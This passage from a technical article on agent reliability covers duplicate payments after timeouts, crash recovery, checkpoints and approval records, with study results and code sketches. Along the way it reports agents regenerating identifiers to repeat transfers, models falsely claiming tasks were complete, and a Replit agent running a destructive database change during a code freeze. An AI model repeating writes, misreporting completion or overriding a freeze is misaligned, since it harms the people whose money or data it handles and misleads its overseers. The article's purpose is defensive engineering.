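Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the second, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking.

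The experiment used three fault levels, with timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%. It also included delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts with other writers. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, 300 in total.

| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
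| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper cut duplicates in every row, but the success columns overstate its performance because a run with a duplicate could still count as successful. At the high fault level, a fifth of the wrapper's runs contained a duplicate, so exactly-once success was at most 80%. Similarly, on the invoice task at the high fault level, the baseline succeeded in 96% of runs but produced duplicates in 76%.

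The groups are also small. The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in all settings, but its p-values for the customer task are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold at the low and medium levels.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from checking, because the baseline's instructions told the agent to omit idempotency keys, while the wrapper's algorithm sends one with every attempt. The results are therefore weaker evidence about services that accept no key than they appear in the table.

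A separate test on the customer task at the medium fault level compared three versions. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in 72%, and a check-only wrapper, which never resent the request, in 80%. Their duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20%. The test used a different configuration from the table, so the figures aren't comparable. They suggest that most of the benefit came from not retrying blindly, and that even a retry after a check carries some risk. The check-only wrapper's duplicates had another source, perhaps the model calling the tool again.

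### Why checking alone cannot guarantee one payment

A better verifier would reduce some of these errors, but it can't remove the risk from a request that is still in flight. Li proves this in Proposition 1 for a non-idempotent write that accepts no key and times out at time *t*₀. The proof compares a world in which the request never takes effect with one in which it takes effect at *t*₀ + δ. The visibility lag is λ.

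A recovery policy is any rule that chooses the next step based on what the caller has observed. Suppose a policy is certain to complete the task in the first world within time *T* of the timeout. The proposition is that if δ > *T* + λ, the same policy is certain to cause a duplicate in the second world.

The proof compares a lost request with one still in flight. If the request is lost, only a resend can complete the task, so the policy resends by *t*₀ + *T*. If the request is in flight, every read-back before *t*₀ + δ + λ returns the same result as if it had been lost. The policy receives the same results in both cases, so it resends in both. In the second case, the original request then takes effect as well as the resend.

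For invoice 1042, suppose the lag is one minute and the policy always gets the supplier paid within ten minutes of the timeout. The original request might take effect twelve minutes after the timeout:

| Time | If the request was lost | If the request is in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Trusted code sends the $500 request | Trusted code sends the $500 request |
| 12:00:30 | Timeout | Timeout |
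| 12:05:00 | Read-back finds nothing | Read-back finds nothing |
| 12:10:00 | Read-back finds nothing, so trusted code pays $500 | Read-back finds nothing, so trusted code pays $500 |
| 12:12:30 | Nothing happens | The original $500 payment takes effect |
| Total paid | $500 | $1,000 |

Neither reading back every second nor using a more capable model would make a difference. Li also tested a wrapper that could read the true current state without lag, and it still produced duplicates in 46% of runs when requests took effect 90 seconds after sending.

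Two solutions don't require a key. The policy can drop the guarantee that the task will finish and leave some payments to a person, or the service can guarantee that a request will take effect within a known time or not at all.

### How long to wait

If that guaranteed time is Δ, trusted code can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then read back. Suppose the payment service documents that it discards any request it hasn't completed within five minutes, and the lag is still one minute. A read-back at 12:06:30 that finds nothing shows that the request didn't complete and never will, so trusted code can safely send it again. If the second attempt times out at 12:07:00, the wait starts again, and the next conclusive read-back is at 12:13:00.

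Li measured what happens when the caller has to guess the limit. Four models ran tasks with a wrapper that intercepted repeated requests. The wrapper held each repeat until a chosen time plus the documented lag had passed since the original request. It then checked for the original request's effect and sent the repeat only if the effect was missing. Late requests always took effect after 90 seconds in one set of runs, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

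| Assumed limit | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Average run | Exactly-once success, 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| 0 seconds | 38% | 2.8 min | 36% | 2.8 min |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 min | – | – |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| 15 minutes | – | – | 71% | 14.3 min |
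| 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 min |

With the fixed delay, waiting 120 seconds solved the problem and added about one minute per run. Waiting 60 seconds barely helped because the wait ended before the late request took effect. With variable delays, even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the simulated worlds, and every resend in those worlds caused a duplicate. Idempotency keys combined with Li's usual wrapper reached 94% under the same delays, in 1.5 minutes per run.

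The percentages depend on these simulated delays, but if the longest delay is unknown, no wait is certain to be long enough.

The task's deadline should limit how long trusted code waits. If invoice 1042 is due next week, trusted code can wait overnight and check the company's bank statement for the payment in the morning, but a deployment that has to fix an outage can't wait that long. When the wait ends, trusted code should resend only if it has a documented limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

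A verifier for the payment might look like this:

```python
def check_payment(operation):
    checked_at = now()                    # Taken before the query starts.
    try:
        payments = service.list_payments(
            reference=operation.reference,
            since=operation.first_sent_at,
        )
    except ServiceError:
        return UNKNOWN

    if len(payments) > 1:
        alert_duplicate(operation, payments)
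        return TRUE                       # Never send another.

    if len(payments) == 1:
        if matches_and_completed(payments[0], operation):
            return TRUE
        return UNKNOWN                    # Pending, or only a partial match.

    if MAX_TIME_IN_FLIGHT is None:        # The service documents no limit.
        return UNKNOWN

    conclusive_from = (operation.last_timeout_at
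                       + MAX_TIME_IN_FLIGHT + VISIBILITY_LAG)
    return FALSE if checked_at >= conclusive_from else UNKNOWN
```

The function returns false for an empty list only after both the documented limit and the lag have passed. If the service documents no limit, the function never returns false, so trusted code never resends the payment on its own.

### Asking a person

The frontier models in LIMBO usually asked for help on the platform without a read-back, and their duplicate rate there was 13%. For other non-idempotent writes without keys, the duplicate rate was 28% with an immediate read-back, which the models used in 96% of runs, and 31% with a lagging one, which they used in 89%.

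Li concludes that a read-back that missed lagging or in-flight effects was worse than none, because agents trusted it instead of asking the operator. The comparison is limited because only one simulated platform had no read-back and the simulated operator always knew the true outcome. It is a reason to be suspicious of an empty read-back, but it doesn't justify removing read-backs that work. After a lost reply, agents that checked an immediate read-back before repeating the request produced duplicates in 0.8% of runs, against 13.4% with a lagging one.

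Extra code can also discourage a model from asking for help. GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often after late commits when Li's wrapper promised to check before any identical retry. The model checked and then retried in 88% of those runs, up from 59%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends that such a wrapper either work silently or state that the outcome is uncertain without claiming to resolve it.

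A person who checks the same list of payments is only repeating the read-back. If an accounts clerk opens the payment company's website at 12:10 and sees no payment, Proposition 1 still applies. The clerk adds information only by finding out whether the original request can still take effect, for example by asking the payment company to trace or cancel it. Trusted code should therefore prompt for that information explicitly.

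Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list what a handoff to a person should contain. For invoice 1042, it could look like this:

| Part of the handoff | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | $500 to the supplier for invoice 1042, sent once at 12:00:00 |
| Known effects | None visible at 12:10:00 |
| Unresolved possibilities | The request was lost, or it is still in flight |
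| Remaining work | Pay the invoice and send the supplier a confirmation |
| Permitted next steps | Confirm the payment, or confirm that the request is dead and allow a resend |
| Resources used | One attempt, two read-backs, ten minutes |

If nobody answers, trusted code must not treat that as permission to pay. The payment stays unresolved, and the agent reports it as unresolved. Trusted code can keep reading back on a schedule while the agent continues with other invoices.

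Sometimes an unconfirmed outcome is the best available result. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated cases, the effect had taken place, but the service offered no way to query it. The evidence was also consistent with a request that had failed or was still pending. None of the policies they tested could confirm completion, and none reported the request as complete.

### Letting the model propose and code refuse

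A person or system still has to choose between reading, waiting, asking and resending, especially when several tasks depend on each other. Waiting for one payment may use up the time needed for another. Zhu and colleagues studied a system in which the model proposes each step and ordinary code allows or refuses it.

The code keeps a list of every state the services could be in, given the observations so far. The model can propose a query, a write, a wait, a compensation or a handoff. Before running the proposal, the code works out what it would do in each listed state, including the effects of requests still in flight. It refuses any action that would add a violation in at least one of those states, however unlikely that state is. Violations include duplicates, writes in the wrong order and writes without valid authorization.

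After the $500 request times out, the code allows a query but refuses a second payment because, as with the RetryBench rule, the first request may have taken effect or may still be pending. It keeps refusing until the evidence rules out both. The code certifies a task as complete only if every state on the list meets the goal and no pending request can undo it.

This system prevents bad actions but doesn't help the model find good ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a planner, a program that searches up to six steps ahead and recommends the next action. They tested it with two locally run models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated situations each, which gave 58 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair gave the model the same evidence and used the same code to check its proposals, but only one included the planner's recommendation.

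| | Evidence only | Evidence and planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified completions, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Proposals made | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals refused | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

Advice helped in 21 pairs and never turned a certified completion into a failure. Completions rose from 5 to 15 for gpt-oss-20b and from 4 to 15 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The gains came from 8 of the 19 task families, and the other 11 showed no net change.

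The comparison doesn't show that the planner's search was responsible. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the models would have done as well with advice from simple rules, or with a plain list of the actions the code would allow. In a separate experiment without language models, the planner and three simpler automatic policies each certified 28 of 37 situations. One of the simpler policies followed fixed rules and took 0.14 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 9.5 seconds for the planner. A developer should probably try fixed rules first.

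The system also received a complete list of the ways each service might respond, including possible delays and the results of later attempts. A real caller rarely has such a list. If the real service did something missing from the list, the code could approve a harmful action. The task families had also appeared during development, so the result may not carry over to new kinds of task.

### Compensating for a duplicate

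If a second payment turns up, the company can try to recover the money. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Li writes that "a refunded double charge was still charged". The company may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime, for example. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a refund alone doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded.

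*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups tool calls into transactions and handles each call according to whether compensation is possible. It makes refundable purchases immediately and reverses them if the transaction fails, but holds emails and transfers until the rest of the transaction is ready. In a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out, a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400, while Atomix sent none.

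Holding back the supplier's payment this way avoids paying for a task that later fails, but it doesn't help once the payment request has timed out. Compensation can't replace the earlier options, because trusted code must confirm that two payments exist before it reverses one. If it reversed the only payment, the supplier would go unpaid.

Even a careful system needs compensation, because redelivery can create a duplicate without causing an error that would trigger a read-back. Li tested a wrapper that had access to the outcome of every in-flight request, and it still reached only 87% exactly-once success. Redelivery of writes without keys accounted for 95% of the runs in which the wrapper produced a duplicate. Trusted code should therefore check how many payments exist for an invoice even after a success message.

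A refund request can time out too. Zhu and colleagues treat each compensation as another operation with its own possible outcomes. Trusted code should do the same by creating a separate operation record, naming the exact payment to reverse, and using a key if the refund service accepts one. If the supplier already has the extra $500, the simplest remedy may be a credit against its next invoice, which a person at each company can agree to without moving more money.

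## Keeping the same operation across crashes and rewinds

If the program that sent the $500 request crashes before the timeout, it loses everything in its memory, including the timer, the number of attempts and any reply it had received but not yet saved. The crash doesn't affect the payment service, so the supplier may have the money while the agent's software has no record of the payment.

### What a checkpoint restores

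Agent frameworks, the libraries for building agents, save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's local state, such as its conversation and variables. After a crash, the framework loads the latest checkpoint and resumes from there. Many frameworks also let a user rewind to an earlier checkpoint to undo a mistake or try another approach.

Neither feature undoes an effect outside the agent. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), says developers are responsible for restoring any external system that a tool changes. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that tracks only the file changes an agent makes with three editing tools. If a user rewinds the agent to a point before it paid invoice 1042, the supplier still has the $500. ADK keeps the rewound requests in its log but leaves them out of the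 model's later prompts, so those prompts contain no record of the payment.

The operation record has to survive a rewind. ADK restores session-level state but not app-level or user-level state, so a rewind would erase a record kept in the session along with the conversation. A separate database that no checkpoint covers is a safer place for operation records. After a restore, the harness can add a message listing the operations that trusted code has confirmed since the checkpoint.

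### A crash at four points

Suppose trusted code saves each operation record with the request, the key and the state `created`. It changes the state to `sending` just before the first attempt, and to `confirmed` when it saves the payment number. It waits for the database to confirm each write before continuing.

| Crash during the payment of invoice 1042 | What the restarted code finds | What it does |
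|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the operation record | No record | Creates a record and key, then pays |
| After it writes the record, before it sends the request | `created` | Sends the stored request with the stored key |
| After it sends the request | `sending`, no payment number | Resends with the same key, or starts a read-back if there is no key |
| After the reply, before it saves the reply | `sending`, no payment number | The same |

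If there is no record, the restarted code can safely start over, because trusted code never sends a payment without one. If the record's state is `created`, no attempt has started, so the restarted code can send the request without a read-back, even to a service that doesn't support idempotency keys.

The last two crashes leave identical records because, in the fourth case, the payment number had arrived but was only in memory. The restarted code therefore treats both outcomes as ambiguous. A crash just after the change to `sending`, but before the request goes out, leaves the same record and leads only to an unnecessary resend or read-back.

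The recovery code might look like this:

```python
def recover(operation):
    if operation.state == "confirmed":
        return report_state(operation)

    if operation.state == "created":            # No attempt has started.
        return send_under_retry_policy(operation)

    # "sending": the supplier may or may not have the money.
    if operation.key_still_valid():
        return send_under_retry_policy(operation)   # Same request and key.

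    operation.last_timeout_at = now()           # The crash left no timeout.
    return schedule_read_back(operation)
```

Trusted code should save the number of attempts and the time of the first one before sending anything, so that a restart can't reset the attempt limit or make the code reuse an expired key. The wait before a conclusive read-back normally starts at the timeout. After a crash there is no timeout to count from, so the code counts from the restart, which is later and therefore safer.

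The old process may also still be running. Temporal makes software that runs long jobs as a series of steps, and its *Activity Definition* explains that the service can't detect when a worker has crashed, so it relies on a time limit. If a second worker takes over invoice 1042 while the first is only slow, both may send the request. This is harmless if both requests use the same idempotency key. Without a shared key, the database should let only one worker change `created` to `sending`, and trusted code should make sure the old process has stopped before resending anything.

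*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a similar design by crashing it at several of these points, with a small database of alerts, tickets and cases as the target. In 200 pairs of crash and replay tests, the full system repeated no effects, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

Xu then removed parts of the full system. Without the system's stored records, the target still prevented every duplicate by checking for repeated keys, but none of the 170 relevant effects had a completed entry in the agent's records. When the system kept the records but did not query the target after a crash, all 100 crashes between the effect and the saved result stayed unresolved. For invoice 1042, a key alone would stop a second payment, but the company might not know that it had made the first.

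The full system handled about one-seventh as many operations as a version with almost none of these safeguards, though it also did extra work to make its audit log tamper-evident. The slowdown wouldn't affect a system that makes a few payments a minute. The study is a single-author preprint, and it used model responses recorded in advance, so it didn't test what happens when a model writes the request again after a crash.

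### When the model writes the request again

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a $500 transfer at a simulated bank. The agent, running in Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B, generated a reference that the bank used to recognise duplicate transfers. After the transfer went through, a malformed reply from a receipt service crashed the agent, and the framework restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model requested the transfer again with a new reference, so the bank paid another $500.

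All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 without a restore did. Ten trials with one model don't give a general failure rate, and the result depends on letting the model generate the reference. But the model probably couldn't have avoided the mistake, because the restored conversation contained neither the transfer nor the old reference. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, rounding errors in the hardware can change what it writes.

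*When to Cross the Rubicon*, a study of crash recovery, suggests a lower rate. It found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, according to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026).

Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of side-effect problems across 12 agent frameworks, including tools that run again when LangGraph resumes, emails that CrewAI sends twice and repeated charges in n8n. These counts can't be used to rank the frameworks, because popular frameworks will attract more reports and not every report involves a restore. Zheng and colleagues found no framework among the 12 that enforces exactly-once execution of tools.

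A similar problem can occur without a crash or a lost reply. Some agents write short programs that make several calls, and such a program can fail after only some of the calls have taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 of these failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, email and payments. In 70.6% of the failures, the agent rewrote the program and made the same writes again.

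Many of these repeats did no harm. In a sample of 143 failures where the database confirmed that some writes had taken effect, 30 recoveries caused harm. Weighting the sample to represent all the failures gives an estimated harm rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the rest deleted data or made a new, incorrect write, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs used older models, so the rate for current ones may differ.

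Asking the model to track identifiers didn't help in a small pilot with gpt-oss-20b. The wrapper returned the stored result whenever the model reused an identifier, but harm occurred in 5 of 17 episodes with the wrapper and 6 of 17 without it. In one version of the test, the wrapper reported three conflicts when the model repeated finished work. Each time, the model generated a new identifier.

Trusted code avoids this problem for invoice 1042 because it finds the existing record by invoice number. Developers have two other remedies for tasks without such a number.

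### Replaying recorded results

Durable execution lets a program recover from a crash without calling the model again for decisions it has already made. In Temporal, developers separate workflow code, which must behave the same way each time it runs, from activities, which contain any code that interacts with external systems. Temporal saves the result of each finished activity in an event history. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating the finished activities.

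An agent's model calls and tool calls can both be activities, as they are in Temporal's *Google ADK integration*. If the model had already written the call to pay invoice 1042, the replay returns that exact call, including the memo. If the payment activity had also reported its result, the replay returns the payment number too.

Temporal records an activity only when it returns or fails. If the $500 payment goes through and the worker crashes before reporting it, Temporal runs the activity again. The workflow history then shows one completed payment, but the payment code may have run twice, so the activity still needs an idempotency key or a read-back.

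Replay also depends on a complete log and an unchanged program. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions:

- The task, code and configuration stay fixed.
- The program behaves the same way whenever it has the same state and inputs.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- Before returning a recorded result, the software checks that it belongs to the same position and the same request.

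A developer could break the first condition by deploying a new prompt between the crash and the restart. The fourth condition prevents a call to pay invoice 1043 from getting the saved result for invoice 1042.

Recorded results don't prevent a second payment request after a rewind to a point before the payment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns recorded results up to the chosen checkpoint and runs everything after it live. Users want the live run because the model would otherwise make the same choices again. But if that run includes the supplier's payment, the payment service receives another request.

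### The same intent or a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log for rewinds. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, the program compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same intent as an earlier one, the program returns the old response without running the tool. If the intent is different, the program blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit new branch.

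Suppose a user rewinds the agent to before it paid $500 for invoice 1042. If the model requests the same payment with a new reference, it gets the original payment number and the supplier isn't paid again. If it requests $450 instead, the log blocks the call, and whoever opens the new branch can see that the supplier already has the $500.

| Event | Durable execution | Effect log |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after the result is in the log | Returns the saved result | Returns the saved result |
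| Crash after the payment, before the result is in the log | Runs the payment again, so it needs a key or a read-back | Has no result to return, so it needs a key or a read-back |
| Rewind to before the payment | Runs the new payment call | Returns the old result for the same intent |
| Different amount after a rewind | Runs the new payment call | Blocks the call until someone opens a new branch |

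Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but haven't evaluated an implementation of the remedy, so its error rate is unknown. The error rate matters because the remedy uses a small language model to judge whether two calls have the same intent, and they acknowledge that the model may misjudge a call. The model's advantages are that it needs no description of each tool's fields, can handle new tools and runs only after a restore.

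If the judge treats invoices 1042 and 1043 as the same payment, the supplier never gets the second $500. If it treats a repeat as a new payment, the log blocks the call. That does little harm as long as a person has to open the branch, but if the agent can open it, the supplier may be paid twice. In RetryBench, one misleading line in the prompt changed a model's decisions, and this judge would be reading text that another model wrote.

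Replacing the judge with a fixed comparison of the arguments isn't enough either. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against their 30 harmful recoveries and found that a strict comparison would have matched every harmful write to an earlier call in 14 of them. Looser comparisons raised this to as many as 18. But in 30 episodes, many of them harmless, the comparison would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again.

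Trusted code should therefore search the effect log for payments by invoice number, as it already does to find the operation record. AWS describes a similar log, where code checks for a stored result under a stable key before running an operation. If a tool has no identifier like an invoice number, a model could still flag suspicious calls, but only a person should be able to approve a repeat.

Pan, in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property*, recommends setting a policy for each tool in advance. When a call is repeated, the runtime follows that policy and returns the old result, refuses the call, or runs it again because a person explicitly requested it. This keeps a model from authorising a second payment by writing that it will "try again". The recommendation is a practitioner's advice rather than a tested result.

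### What frameworks run again

Framework documentation can be misleading because "replay" means opposite things in Temporal and LangGraph. In Temporal, a replay returns the saved results of finished activities. LangChain's framework, LangGraph, builds an agent from connected steps called nodes. According to LangChain's *use time travel*, a replay in LangGraph reruns every node after the checkpoint, including model calls and API requests.

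The table shows what happens when four frameworks resume after a crash.

| Framework | What runs again | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The interrupted node from its beginning, except for finished tasks inside it | Put each side effect in its own task, and use keys or check for existing results |
| Temporal | Any activity that hasn't reported a result | Make activities small and idempotent |
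| Google ADK | The tool call that hadn't returned | Make tools such as purchases check for earlier runs |
| AWS durable execution | The interrupted step, by default | Turn off repeats for steps that aren't idempotent |

All four leave it to the developer or the service to prevent duplicate effects. Google's *Resume stopped agents* warns that tools run at least once and may run more than once.

Suppose a LangGraph node pays invoice 1042 and then adds an entry to the company's accounts. If the program crashes while writing the entry, LangGraph reruns the whole node, including the payment. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each action in a task, so that LangGraph can retrieve the saved payment result and repeat only the entry.

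LangGraph also restarts a node after pausing for a person's input, so a payment placed before the pause can run twice without any crash. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer asks for a supported way to detect the restart, having found only an internal flag that is also set during ordinary retries. Looking up the operation record works for both restarts after a pause and ordinary retries.

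The framework's settings determine how much progress a crash can erase. LangGraph's `exit` mode saves only when a run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person, so it can't recover from a crash mid-run. The `async` mode saves while the next step runs, and a crash can lose that save. The `sync` mode saves before the next step starts, which makes it the best choice for payments, but a crash after the payment and before the save can still cause a second payment.

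AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a setting that works like the `sending` state. By default, the library records the start of a step but runs the code without waiting for the record to be saved. In at-most-once mode, it waits, and if a crash then interrupts the step, it raises a `StepInterrupted` error instead of running the code again. The at-most-once limit applies to each retry separately, so developers also have to turn retries off to prevent the step from running more than once.

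If the program crashes after saving the start record but before sending the request, the supplier gets nothing, even though AWS claims that this combination makes a step run exactly once. Trusted code should treat `StepInterrupted` as an ambiguous outcome and start a read-back.

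## What an approval has to record

Idempotency keys, read-backs and saved records can stop a system from paying invoice 1042 twice, but they don't show that anyone authorized the payment. An approval records a person's decision to permit one specified operation within a stated time. Trusted code must be able to compare the approval with the request it is about to send, so the record has to include the operation and the time limit as well as the decision.

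### Approving a goal or an operation

Suppose an accounts clerk is asked "Pay the supplier?" and clicks "Approve". The clerk has approved a goal, but the agent still has to choose the invoice, the amount, and the accounts to send the money from and to. If the model misreads $500 as $5,000, the clerk's approval still covers the payment. Asking "Pay $500 from the operating account to the supplier's account ending 0135 for invoice 1042, now?" would leave the agent nothing to choose.

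UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* contrasts the two approaches using the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone". An agent that starts work on this goal discovers the students, scores and recipients when it already has the power to change them. The lecture recommends that the agent first prepare an exact intent, which a person approves and code then executes. It cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change on a live database during a code freeze, deleting records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The data was later restored. The freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and nobody had seen the exact change before it ran.

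An approval has to record more than the tool's name. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped from an order. The phone has arrived, but its case has not. Approval of "cancel order" doesn't specify that the phone stays on the order, that the refund is 35, or which payment method receives it.

Asking for this much detail every time would be tiresome, so the lecture reserves exact approval for actions with outside consequences, such as emails and deployments. A supplier payment clearly belongs in this group. Reading files needs no approval, and destructive actions need two people or an emergency procedure.

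### The record for invoice 1042

For the $500 payment, the record might look like this, with the digest and the single-use number shortened:

```json
{
  "operation_id": "op-5521",
  "intent": {
    "action": "create_payment",
    "invoice": "1042",
    "payee_account": "004417720135",
    "source_account": "operating",
    "amount": "500.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "memo": "Invoice 1042",
    "preconditions": {
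      "invoice_status": "open",
      "amount_due": "500.00",
      "payee_account_on_file": "004417720135",
      "supplier_blocked": false
    }
  },
  "intent_sha256": "9c41...e7",
  "approver": "j.ortiz",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T11:55:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T12:10:00Z",
  "nonce": "51f0...3a"
}
```

`intent_sha256` is the SHA-256 hash of everything under `intent`. Before sending the payment, trusted code recomputes the hash from the stored request and its preconditions, and doesn't send the payment if the two hashes differ. The record also keeps the full intent, because nobody can work out what the clerk saw from the hash. Any program can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who approved the payment. The record therefore has to be in storage that only trusted code can write to, or include a code made with a secret key, as in Zhang and colleagues' system.

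`approver` identifies the person who decided. Trusted code should take it from the clerk's login, never from the model's text. An auditor can't tell from a shared name such as "admin" who made the decision.

`issued_at` is the time of the clerk's decision, and `expires_at` is the time after which trusted code must request a new approval. The lecture's example allows 15 minutes. Both times should come from trusted code's own clock.

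`nonce` is a random number that trusted code accepts only once. Without it, one approval could authorise a second, identical $500 payment before 12:10. The nonce also distinguishes intentional repeats, such as the two identical $20 gift cards mentioned earlier, which could have the same digest but need two approvals with different nonces. It is separate from the idempotency key, which the payment service checks.

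The `preconditions` are facts the clerk relied on that aren't in the payment request. The lecture recommends checking them again as late as practical before execution. If one has changed, trusted code should stop and prepare a new intent for review, because the clerk approved the payment under different circumstances. A fact is worth including if a change in it would have changed the clerk's mind. For example, "The operating account holds at least $500" is a better precondition than "The operating account holds exactly $81,204.17", which would invalidate the approval whenever another bill was paid.

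Even if trusted code checks the preconditions just before sending the request, a clerk could enter a credit note in between. If the preconditions are in the company's own database, the code can prevent this by locking the invoice until it has checked them and sent the request.

The table shows how the record responds to changes after the clerk's decision.

| Change after approval | Still valid? | Reason |
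|---|---|---|
| The fields arrive in a different order | Yes | Trusted code puts them in a fixed order before computing the digest |
| The model writes "500" instead of "500.00" | Yes | The wrapper writes both as "500.00" |
| The model rewords the memo in a second call | Yes | Trusted code sends the stored request with the original memo |
| The amount becomes $450 | No | The digest changes |
| The payee's account changes in the request | No | The digest changes |
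| A clerk enters a $50 credit note | No | The request is the same, but the amount due is now $450 |
| The time passes 12:10 | No | The approval has expired |
| Another payment uses the same approval | No | Trusted code has already accepted the single-use number |

A payment of $450 needs a new approval even though it is less than the approved amount. The clerk hasn't seen the reason for the change, and the supplier might dispute the lower payment.

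A valid approval doesn't override other rules. The lecture separates approval from three earlier checks: whether the request has the right fields, whether the things it names exist, and whether this agent may request that kind of action. If company policy bars the agent from paying more than $1,000, a clerk's approval of a $5,000 payment should not allow it.

### Putting the arguments in canonical form

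The first two rows of the table depend on canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data. A hash function works on bytes. These two requests mean the same thing but have different digests:

```text
{"invoice": "1042", "amount": "500.00"}
{"amount":"500.00","invoice":"1042"}
```

RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a standard solution for JSON, the text format used in these examples. JCS removes the spaces between elements. According to pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization*, it also sorts the fields of every object but keeps lists in their original order. JCS turns both requests above into the second one, so they get the same digest.

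JCS standardizes only the JSON notation, so the wrapper still has to choose between "500" and "500.00". The wrapper should also fill in defaults. Otherwise, if a request omits the currency and the service uses the account's currency, someone could change that account setting and alter the payment without changing the digest.

If a developer normalises too little, harmless differences invalidate good approvals, so the payment doesn't go out and the clerk has to approve it again. The RFC Editor notes that JCS preserves text exactly as it is, so an accented letter in a supplier's name can produce two different digests, depending on how the software encodes it. A clerk who keeps getting the same approval request for no visible reason may stop reading it.

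Normalising too much is worse, because different payments can then have the same digest. Removing leading zeros is harmless for an amount, but "0044" and "44" may be different accounts. Rounding amounts to whole dollars would let $500.49 go out under an approval for $500. Suppose a batch has one list of payees and another of amounts, in matching order. If the code sorts each list separately, swapping two payees' amounts leaves the digest unchanged.

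Long numbers can cause the same problem by accident. IETF's *draft-rundgren-json-canonicalization-scheme* (2019), an early version of the standard, requires numbers to fit a common format called double precision, which can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. Software that reads account number 9007199254740993 in this format stores 9007199254740992, which may be someone else's account. Account numbers and amounts should therefore be text.

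The safest arrangement is for trusted code to normalise the request once, then show the clerk the normalised version, compute the digest from it and send that same version to the service. The clerk then has a chance to notice if a normalisation rule is wrong. If trusted code hashes the normalised version but sends the original, the service may make a different payment from the one the clerk approved.

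### A precedent in payment law

European payment law ties approvals to exact payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the payment provider may accept only once.

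For remote electronic payments, Article 5 also requires "dynamic linking". The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) leave the choice of technology open, and mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities.

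The requirement closely matches the digest and single-use number in the record for invoice 1042, but it covers fewer fields. Article 5 doesn't mention an invoice number, so it doesn't distinguish invoice 1042 from invoice 1043 when the supplier and amount are the same. For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this doesn't fix the amount each payee receives. An agent's approval should include the amount of each payment, because otherwise the agent could move money between invoices without changing the approved total.

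The Regulation also gives providers some freedom in how they identify the payee. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* answers a question about devices that accept only digits and so can't process a full international account number. Under that answer, the code may include part of the account number, or none of it, provided that the system still meets all the requirements of Article 5(1). The digest is one way to achieve the result the law requires.

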